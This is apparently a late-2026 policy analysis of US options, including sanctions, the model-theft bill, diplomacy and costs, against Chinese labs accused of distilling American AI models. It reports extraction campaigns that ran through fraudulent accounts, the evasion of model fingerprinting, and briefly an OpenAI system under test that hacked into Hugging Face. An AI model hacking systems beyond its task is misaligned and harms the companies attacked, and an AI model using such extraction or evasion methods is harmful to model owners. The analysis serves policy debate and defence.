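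An error rate of 5 to 10 per cent is too high for imposing a penalty, but low enough to justify an inquiry. OFAC can demand records from American companies, and with a copy of the weights it could run the stronger tests. It would be wise to run them even when a host passes the first test, because *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery et al., 2025) showed that a dishonest host could evade ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful.

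None of this would identify a new model trained on K3's answers. Its weights would have their own random starting point, so investigators who compared them with K3's would correctly find no common origin. They would have to look for traces of K3 in the new model's writing, the same kind of weak evidence they have for Claude's influence on K3. Treasury would also struggle to call such a model Moonshot's property, since Moonshot's licence does not forbid distillation.

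### Companies that do more than the law requires

American companies might drop K3 even where a block allowed them to keep it. They have already seen sanctions affect the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, removed about a dozen Russian programmers from the list of maintainers, the people responsible for particular parts of the code. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said the programmers could return if they provided enough documentation. Another developer, James Bottomley, explained some days later that the problem was programmers whose employers were on OFAC's list or controlled by companies on it.

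The removals were partly justified, because working closely with a blocked company's staff can break the law. But the project removed the programmers before explaining why, and they had to show that they were eligible to return. Their code stayed in the kernel, and people everywhere kept using it. Similarly, Moonshot's engineers could lose their place in shared projects while K3 stayed in use.

Hugging Face would have a strong reason to go further and remove K3. It earns little or nothing from a free download, but if OFAC later decided that each download was a violation, the maximum penalty for 1,000 downloads would be about $378 million at the 2025 rate. OFAC rarely seeks the maximum and might well lose the argument, but Hugging Face's lawyers could reasonably decide that keeping the page was not worth the risk.

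Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). The parties expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027, and Nvidia has warned that government restrictions on Chinese models could hurt the business, as The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports. As Hugging Face's owner, Nvidia may not want a fight with the government over K3, because it needs export licences from Commerce for some of its chips. But it also benefits when people run large open models, since they need its chips to do so, and it offers K3 on its own site.

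Over-compliance would be a much bigger problem if OFAC listed Alibaba. Hugging Face would have to decide what to do about more than 151,000 Qwen derivatives, most of them made by people with no connection to Alibaba. Checking each for five minutes would take over 12,000 hours. A cautious platform would probably use an automatic filter instead, which would remove some harmless models and miss any derivatives that didn't mention Qwen.

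Some officials might welcome this caution. Axios reported in July that the administration could get companies to drop Chinese models without an outright ban, through procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure. That approach works best on large, well-known companies. A small start-up running K3 on a rented server has less to fear and may save a lot of money by keeping the model.

A general licence can undo some of the damage from sanctions, but it may come late. GitHub restricted the accounts of developers in Iran in 2019 because of US sanctions. It restored full service in January 2021, after OFAC gave it a licence.

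### Old copies and future versions

A block would harm Moonshot's future models more than it would restrict K3. Existing copies of K3 will keep working, but many users will soon want a newer model. Hugging Face (2026) found that interest in an open model usually peaks soon after its release and lasts about six weeks on average. A company that has built a product on K3 will probably keep using it for much longer.

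Moonshot could still publish the weights of its next model on ModelScope, and Americans could probably download them legally if weights count as information. But the new model would be harder to use, because a new design often needs new code in the programs that run models. K3's page on Hugging Face gives instructions for two of these programs, vLLM and SGLang, and vLLM belongs to a foundation within the Linux Foundation. If that foundation followed the Linux kernel's example, it would stop working with Moonshot's engineers. American programmers could write the code themselves from Moonshot's published papers, but it would take longer.

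A block would be most effective against Moonshot's American revenue. The company's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). That was four months before K3, and the article does not show how much came from Americans. OFAC could stop American API payments and any revenue share from American clouds, but not income from Chinese partners. According to Outlook Business, the Chinese IT company Chinasoft said in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot.

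Computing power may matter even more to the next model. Moonshot estimates that US restrictions could double the time between its major releases, and Kimi K4 may not appear until 2027, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026). Those restrictions do not depend on sanctions, but a block would add to them by stopping Moonshot from renting servers in the United States.

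## What has Washington done about distillation so far, and what has held it back?

As of 8 December 2026, Washington had repeatedly accused Chinese laboratories of distillation but did not appear to have sanctioned or listed any of them for it. Zhou made the clearest statement on this in mid-October, saying that Commerce had put no Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to list such developers in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The best-documented reason for the delay is diplomatic. Officials approved an Entity List entry for DeepSeek in 2025, but the administration held it back to avoid friction with Beijing.

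| Date in 2026 | Action | Is it about distillation? | Does it bind any company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April | A House committee approves a bill on model theft | Yes | No |
| 23 April | The White House science office issues memorandum NSTM-4 | Yes | No |
| 24 April | The State Department warns other governments and sends Beijing a formal message | Yes | No |
| 21 and 22 July | Bessent threatens sanctions, and Kratsios accuses Moonshot | Yes | No |
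| 8 September | The NSA, FBI and CISA publish their advisory | Yes | No |
| 19 October | The State Department sanctions Zhisuan and its backers under PAIPA | No | Yes |
| 22 October | Two House members announce a bill on federal guidance | Yes | No |
| 19 November | The chip rule takes effect | No | Yes |
| 23 November | Commerce lists Megaspeed and six related firms | No | Yes |

Washington has taken no action on distillation that binds a company; its binding actions address other issues. Even the September advisory, which called the laboratories' tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*), imposed no penalties.

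### The April memorandum

Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy addressed NSTM-4 to the heads of federal departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The memorandum assigns tasks to the government and gives companies no new duties. According to Just Security, it commits the administration to tell American developers what it knows about the campaigns, help them coordinate with one another, work with them on defences, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. Only the last commitment could lead to sanctions, and it does not require the administration to adopt any measure.

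The memo did not name any company (Defense One, 2026). In it, Kratsios conceded that models built through covert distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times). That concession fits awkwardly with his July accusation against Moonshot, because Kimi K3 rivalled the model that Moonshot had supposedly distilled.

An American AI laboratory that spots a network of fake accounts could warn its competitors, but sharing information with them raises antitrust concerns. Just Security, citing Bloomberg, reports that in April American developers were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what the existing guidance allowed. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify the rules. In 2014, those agencies had reassured companies about sharing cybersecurity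 information. Similar guidance on distillation would take little effort and would not require a confrontation with Beijing.

On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Washington needs other countries' help to shut down the foreign resellers that supply accounts to Chinese laboratories. China's foreign ministry called the American claims groundless and said they smeared the achievements of China's AI industry (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

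### The DeepSeek listing that never appeared

Reuters, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported on 17 June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. The administration had held off because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, notes that a listing normally follows once the agencies have signed off.

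The approval doesn't show that the committee regards distillation as grounds for a listing. American officials had accused DeepSeek in 2025 of supporting China's military, which is closer to Commerce's grounds for listing Zhipu. The committee also acted before OpenAI and Anthropic made their detailed accusations in February 2026. It may still have considered distillation, since David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

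DeepSeek's case shows that a listing can fail after the agencies have agreed on it. The committee found the evidence good enough to approve a listing, but the administration didn't publish it. Much of the argument for sanctions assumes that Washington first needs better evidence. Better evidence of distillation might make a listing easier to defend in public, but it would not remove the diplomatic objection.

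### Talks with Beijing

The White House issued NSTM-4 three weeks before a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping planned for 14 May, The Next Web noted. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that Trump might not want to upset Xi before the visit.

Under the trade truce of November 2025, Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, and Beijing suspended new export controls on rare earths, minerals that many American manufacturers need. If Commerce published more than 100 withheld listings at once, Beijing could treat that as a breach and bring its controls back.

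AI has since become a subject of the talks. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

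Those reported agreements concern safety and weapons, not distillation. Reuters reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Washington wants China to stop the covert campaigns, but Beijing does not accept that the technique is wrong.

Washington has still acted against Chinese technology companies during the talks, imposing the PAIPA sanctions, the chip rule and the Megaspeed listings in October and November. But a jury had already convicted the founder of Zhisuan, a start-up, Megaspeed is based in Singapore, and the chip rule applies to Chinese-owned companies generally without accusing any of them. A block on Moonshot, by contrast, would publicly accuse one of China's best-known laboratories of theft. This pattern fits the diplomatic explanation, though officials may also have doubts about their legal case.

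### The model-theft bill

A bill in Congress would require the government to name distillers publicly. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, on 15 April. A week later, the Foreign Affairs Committee amended it and approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

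Suppose the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, in the form in which its sponsors introduced it:

1. By 30 June, 180 days later, the State Department and the agencies that oversee export controls would have to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" and which had supplied the accounts. They would also have to assess the damage and compare methods of detection.
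2. By 30 July, Commerce would have to report the findings to Congress. It would update them every year for three years.
3. The State Department would have to publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" on its website, naming those who had carried out or directed attacks in the past year.
4. By 30 July, the Entity List committee would have to vote on whether to list certain attackers and account suppliers, along with affiliates linked to them by ownership of at least 50 per cent.
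5. The president could block the property of any attacker or account supplier that the assessments had identified, but he would not have to.

The bill defines an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The distiller must also have evaded access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid training on the model's answers. Officials may infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and pattern, the use of coordinated accounts, and how closely their timing matches another model's development schedule. Training that follows the owner's terms is exempt, and models with published weights, such as OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, fall outside the definition.

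This definition would settle the hardest legal question about distillation, because the government would not have to show misappropriation or a trade secret. The bill also directly covers resellers who knowingly give Chinese laboratories access that a developer's location rules forbid. Existing law applies to these resellers mainly for supporting someone else's offence.

But the definition has no minimum scale, although Bessent, Kratsios and the September advisory all stressed "industrial-scale" campaigns. It can also apply to foreign companies outside China, because the bill treats any foreign company that carries out an attack as an "entity of concern". A French start-up that trained a small model on a few thousand of GPT's answers, in breach of OpenAI's terms, would count as one. American developers could make more conduct sanctionable by rewriting their terms. Officials would presumably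 ignore small cases, but the bill leaves that to their judgement.

The bill may also miss distillers that only bought transcripts from vendors, as SenseTime did. It describes an attack in terms of querying a model, so such a company could argue that it had not carried out an attack. The existing cyber order is broader here because it can reach a buyer who knew how the seller got the material.

The dates in the bill would limit its effect on many past campaigns. As introduced, it requires an Entity List vote only on attacks that occur after the first assessment is complete. If the agencies took the full 180 days, the vote due 30 days later could consider only about a month of conduct. Alibaba's campaign of May to July 2026 would not trigger a vote. Most of that campaign would also be more than a year old by the end of June 2027, so it might not put Alibaba on the public list either. The blocking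 power has no such limit, because it covers companies that the first assessment identifies as past attackers. Just Security describes the required vote more broadly, as covering entities identified through the assessment process, and the committee's amendments may have changed this part.

The bill would give the government more new duties than new powers. Commerce can already list a distiller, and the president can block one under IEEPA. The bill's blocking clause lets him do so "pursuant to" that law but does not waive its requirement for a national emergency, which Congress waived in PAIPA. He would also act through the secretary of state, so Bessent would not control the decision.

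A compulsory vote would not have secured DeepSeek's listing either, since the committee had already approved it and the administration then withheld it. The bill's public list might make more difference. The bill requires the State Department to maintain and publish the list, so an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing would have to break the law, delay the assessment or conclude that a laboratory had carried out no attack. The list itself would carry no penalty, but banks and cloud companies would notice it.

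Just Security defends leaving sanctions optional. If the president had to impose them, he could not postpone them during negotiations or offer to drop them in return for an end to the distillation campaigns. That is a good reason for discretion if he uses it to bargain over distillation, but a weaker one if he gives up action on distillation to protect a deal on another issue, which the bill would not prevent.

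The bill would punish distillers, but it would not make distillation technically harder. Distillers also still need chips to train the student model. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, therefore overstates both the problem and the remedy when it says the bill "closes a loophole" that lets China get around American chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own.

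After the committee's vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. In mid-November, Hansen was urging Congress to pass it, which suggests it had not yet become law.

### The defence bill and federal guidance

H.R. 8283 could also become law as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes with many other measures attached. Just Security raised this possibility in the spring. In June FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026) asked Congress to include the model-theft bill among several export-control measures. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027.

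The 8 December 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) appears to be the version the two chambers negotiated, because it provides for a joint explanatory statement. None of its section headings on procurement and research mentions distillation, but a sanctions measure would more naturally go in the division that authorises the State Department or in the one called "Other Matters". Whether the text contains H.R. 8283 or anything like it is unconfirmed. If it does, the 180 days for the assessment would begin only when the defence bill became law.

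In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, sponsored a milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 22 October 2026). The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It would also set up a roundtable of government and industry to develop standards for using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

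Harrigan told Johnson that foreign competitors could stay six to 12 months behind the United States while spending 5 to 10 per cent as much, then invest heavily and overtake it if the American market faltered. Voluntary guidance would address only the first part of that strategy, by making American models harder to copy. It would not penalise a laboratory that copied one anyway.

Much of this guidance would repeat other work. NSTM-4 already commits agencies to developing best practices with industry, the September advisory recommends defences, and H.R. 8283 would require Commerce to publish its own guide. Johnson says NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models, and that might be more useful than the guidance itself. If Congress passed both bills, the government could end up using one definition to decide whom to punish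 and another to advise companies on what to block.

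## Would sanctions change what Chinese developers do, and what would they cost?

Sanctions would hurt some Chinese laboratories much more than others, and they probably would not stop distillation by themselves. Alibaba has a lot of foreign business to lose, Moonshot has some, and DeepSeek has very little. By late November 2026, American developers' defences were reportedly already delaying one Chinese model, and the new chip rule might delay others. How much sanctions would hurt Americans depends mainly on whether they could keep using published models and whether Beijing retaliated by restricting rare earth exports.

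### The case for raising the cost in stages

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who advised on sanctions and export controls, makes the fullest argument for sanctions in Just Security. He thinks laboratories distil because they expect a large benefit and almost no cost. American developers can close accounts, but he calls this "triage", because the laboratories lose nothing by trying again. He wants the government to impose costs in three phases:

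1. Commerce puts DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for licences and an exception for talks on AI safety.
2. The president signs a new order under IEEPA. It forbids American cloud companies to rent these laboratories computing power for training, and lets Treasury block the people who ran the campaigns and the resellers who supplied the accounts.
3. If the laboratories carry on, Treasury blocks them entirely and threatens to do the same to foreign cloud companies that serve them.

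At each stage, Washington would state its conditions for relief, such as "verifiable commitments" to stop distilling and dismantle the networks of fake accounts. Khawam argues that an immediate full block would invite retaliation and use up the threat before it could change anyone's behaviour.

It would be difficult to verify that a laboratory had stopped distilling, because it could close its fake accounts and buy transcripts from vendors instead, as SenseTime did. Anthropic would then see only the vendors' customers. The chip rule of November 2026 has also weakened the second phase, because giving up distillation would no longer let Moonshot keep its overseas servers. Commerce could recover some of that leverage if its licensing decisions favoured laboratories that had stopped distilling.

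IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also concludes that private companies probably cannot close the gaps alone, but its proposals are more cautious. It recommends that the government consider Entity List additions and assess the merits of PAIPA sanctions, which Khawam would leave for later.

An article in Lawfare objects that Khawam's measures restrict what the laboratories can obtain without changing why they want it. Scarce resources already push Chinese companies to follow their government's priorities, and sanctions could make them more dependent on the state. Such dependence is plausible for a laboratory that loses foreign computing and turns to state-backed suppliers, but sanctions could slow its work even if its aims stayed the same.

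### What American companies object to

In an interview hours after Bessent first threatened sanctions, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the Chinese models "excellent" and said that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them (Axios, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). He rejected the idea that a downloaded model gives Beijing access to the company using it, saying that a company can run it in isolation. He also said that distillation, like other learning, "is fundamental to intelligence".

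The comparison with learning does not address the complaint about false names and broken terms. But Huang accepted that companies should face consequences for violating contracts or privacy. He mainly opposed a ban on Chinese models, and penalizing Moonshot for its fake accounts would be compatible with most of what he said.

Huang also has a financial interest. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that when people use more AI, "you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers". He also wants to sell chips in China, a market he valued at $50 billion, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). His financial interest doesn't make him wrong about isolation, and a company can test that claim by disconnecting a server from the internet. But isolation would not reveal a model's hidden tendency to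 write insecure code.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, based his objection to restricting Chinese models on an attack in July 2026, when an OpenAI system under test hacked into his company. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he said the system took about 17,000 actions in four and a half days. He said Hugging Face could not use a commercial API to defend itself because the safeguards blocked cybersecurity work, so it ran an open model on its own machines, Nvidia's modified version of a Chinese one. In further remarks translated by the Chinese state broadcaster 国际在线 in *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功* (2026), he says Washington should "absolutely not" restrict access to Chinese models, because doing so would weaken the people defending against attacks.

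Delangue also has a financial interest, because Hugging Face sells hosting to developers who use open models (Nusca, 2026, *What Hugging Face means for Nvidia*). Still, the attack is a good argument against banning open models. It is a weaker argument against blocking a developer, because Hugging Face was running Nvidia's version on its own servers, and a block would probably not have prevented that.

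Start-ups are more worried about price. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Claude Fable 5, $15 from Kimi K3 and 87 cents from DeepSeek V4. A start-up that generated 10 billion tokens a year would pay $500,000, $150,000 or $8,700, plus the cost of its prompts. The cheapest model may need more attempts to do the same work, but the price gap is large enough that some products would make money only with a cheaper model.

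Nearly 200 start-ups asked the administration in July not to cut off Chinese open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Suhail Doshi, one of the founders involved, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" under a ban, but he gave no figures. A block with a general licence for published weights would do much less damage, though start-ups would lose access to the developers' own APIs and might pay more to an American host.

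Doshi also said a ban would be "great for Anthropic", because start-ups would have to buy its models. Some reporting supports the suspicion that sanctions would protect American laboratories. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the White House considered restrictions partly because Chinese models might threaten the viability of American AI companies. The Next Web says Anthropic and OpenAI pushed hardest for curbs.

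OpenAI's position is mixed. Its president, Greg Brockman, said on 23 July that he did not support a ban, according to Fortune (2026). The next day about 25 companies published an open letter defending open-weight models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had signed. By August more than 200 organisations had signed, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defends distillation as a common technique but supports "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction.

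Washington could design the sanctions to answer the charge of protectionism. If it lifted sanctions on a laboratory once it stopped distilling, and let Americans keep using published weights in the meantime, Anthropic would gain little from reduced competition. A permanent ban on Chinese models would protect Anthropic's sales even from laboratories that had never distilled its models.

### The charge of hypocrisy

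American laboratories trained their own models on text copied from the web, often without permission, and copyright owners are suing them. When Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in February 2026, Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival model Grok, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

Khawam concedes that some of this copying may have violated websites' terms of service. He replies that the Chinese laboratories deliberately evaded access controls with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that copyright owners can sue American laboratories in the United States, whereas Anthropic would find it much harder to enforce a judgment against Moonshot. The second reply is stronger because it gives a reason for the government to step in. The first shows that the Chinese campaigns involved more deception, but that difference may not matter much to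 an author whose book was used for training without permission.

Khawam says the comparison is irrelevant because Washington's real interest is keeping American capabilities out of Chinese military systems. That is a serious reason to act, but it doesn't fit well with Bessent's talk of theft. If military use is the problem, Treasury would have good reason to sanction a laboratory that supplied the Chinese army, whether or not it had distilled anything, but little reason to sanction a company that distilled Claude to build a homework tutor.

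### What each laboratory has to lose

Sanctions deter a laboratory from distillation only if it expects to lose more from them than it gains by distilling. Suppose distillation saves a laboratory $50 million on a new model, and a block would cost it $40 million in American revenue. If the laboratory sees a one-in-four chance of a block, its expected loss is $10 million, and it will keep distilling. The administration's decision to withhold DeepSeek's approved listing probably made a block seem less likely.

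Alibaba has the most to lose because it is listed in New York and has shopping and cloud businesses abroad. But fully blocking the company would also hurt its American investors and customers, which makes the threat less believable. Treasury would more plausibly sanction individuals, or a subsidiary if it could find one that did the distilling.

Moonshot could lose its American revenue, but its need for computing power abroad is probably a greater weakness. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing K3. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia servers, according to The Next Web.

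*Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot is now trying to rent more computing capacity in Europe. A block would make that harder, even for a cluster too small to fall under the chip rule, because European companies would have to worry about dollar payments and about Treasury listing them for helping Moonshot.

**Z.AI** has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so it has already lost its legal supply of American hardware. Blocking it would also cut off its American API customers and stop Americans from trading its shares, which have been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026. According to Constantin, Z.AI has partly opened a data centre that uses Chinese chips, which should make further American restrictions easier to bear.

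**DeepSeek** would be the hardest of the four to pressure. A Chinese hedge fund backs it, it has no public shares, and its permissive licences do not require American hosts to pay it. Khawam cites a senior American official who said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. If that is true, a block would cut off little that DeepSeek gets legally.

### What the delays of late 2026 suggest

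On 26 November Reuters reported that Z.AI had missed its target of releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. In The Business Times' version of the report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one unnamed person attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI still hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but the person said the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

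Moonshot estimates that if it lost all its overseas computing, the time between its major releases could double, from six months to a year or more. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. These estimates come from a few anonymous sources, and a laboratory whose model is late has some reason to blame Washington or its competitors.

If the report is right, it adds some evidence on distillation, because a laboratory that gained little from American models would not fall behind when they became harder to query. But the report does not show how much Z.AI gained from American models, and the company may be finding other ways to improve. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion.

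The defences have also become more specific. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a feature that Anthropic introduced in October to stop users from altering the history of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. Developers can make such changes without proving who controls an account, deciding whether distillation is theft, or risking a dispute with Beijing. Asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, Brockman told Axios that it was "definitely a technical issue".

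But Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic had made theirs harder to copy, a person familiar with the company told Reuters. Each developer's defences protect only its own models, so Chinese laboratories can move to whichever good model is easiest to query. The best argument for adding sanctions to technical defences is that they could cover distillation from any American developer. However, Google and Meta could also close much of the gap by adopting similar safeguards.

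The chip rule may delay Chinese models for longer, but it could also encourage distillation, because a laboratory with less computing power has more to gain from a stronger model's answers. Khawam himself describes distillation as one way Chinese companies adapted to earlier chip controls. The rule also has costs for Asian data centres. The Business Times reports that they are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 has dropped 7 per cent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour.

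Sanctions tied to distillation would at least give a laboratory a reason to stop distilling. This would work only if the laboratory believed that Washington would then lift the sanctions, and if Washington could check that the distillation had stopped.

### Huawei's losses and recovery

Huawei is the best-documented example of what American restrictions can do to a Chinese technology company. Commerce put it on the Entity List in May 2019, but its revenue still rose from 859 billion yuan that year to 891 billion in 2020, according to its annual reports. During 2020 Commerce extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. Revenue then fell 29 per cent to 637 billion yuan in 2021, though some of the drop came from Huawei's sale of its Honor phone brand.

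Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan by 2024, and in 2023 it had released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. The listing alone did little visible damage to its sales. Losing an essential supply hurt them badly, but only for a few years. The same delay might hurt an AI laboratory more, because its models go out of date within months. But a laboratory might also recover faster, because it can rent computing power and, unlike Huawei, would not have to rebuild a phone business.

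Huawei's revenue does not show whether the company changed the conduct that Washington objected to. Zhipu's case is more relevant and less encouraging, because Anthropic says the company was still distilling Claude nearly 18 months after its listing. A laboratory can also try to work through new companies. The research company Kharon, cited by Khawam, found that listed Chinese technology companies had set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

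American suppliers lose sales under such restrictions too. In October 2025, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). Blocking a few AI laboratories would cost American companies much less than losing that market, unless Beijing widened the dispute.

### How China could respond

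China's commerce ministry called the July threats "a typical form of AI hegemonism" and cited the American companies that opposed them, but its statement did not specify how China would retaliate.

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows the government to freeze property in China, refuse visas and forbid Chinese companies from dealing with people who help impose foreign sanctions. It also lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out the sanctions. An American cloud company with a business in Shanghai could therefore be sued there if it obeyed Treasury and cut off Moonshot.

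Beijing can also put American companies on its Unreliable Entity List, which restricts their business with China. It added 76 in 2025, up from three in 2024, according to JD Supra's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*. Some of these measures are mostly symbolic. China named 46 American companies in 2026 in retaliation for the Pentagon's expansion of its own list, but the law firm Squire Patton Boggs found that most were already under Chinese restrictions.

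American AI laboratories have little business in China, so Beijing would have to hurt other industries to retaliate effectively. Khawam considers controls on critical minerals the most serious risk. The United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers use in powerful magnets. A dispute about distillation could therefore hurt carmakers that need those magnets.

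Events in autumn 2025 show that retaliation is a real risk. The Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to more than 20,000 additional companies, according to The Wire China (2025), and relations deteriorated sharply. Headlines collected by Mondaq show that China announced worldwide controls on rare earths before the November truce. Listing three laboratories would be a far smaller step, so Beijing might respond less severely. Khawam still recommends preparing for retaliation, and tying each measure to documented conduct so that China does not see it as a general attack on its technology industry.

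Chinese developers could also stop publishing their weights. Moonshot would have less reason to publish if American hosts could no longer pay it, although open models also bring it attention and users elsewhere. Beijing has a political reason to keep Chinese models open. Lichtenberg reports that Xi Jinping presented China as a champion of openness in AI at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. In March a foreign ministry spokesperson said China encourages open source, according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026).

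If Moonshot kept its next model behind an API, Treasury could cut Americans off from it much more easily than from K3. American start-ups would lose a cheap model they could run themselves, and Hugging Face would lose a possible tool for its own defence. Investigators would not have the model's weights, which they need for the most reliable tests of what it learned from Claude.
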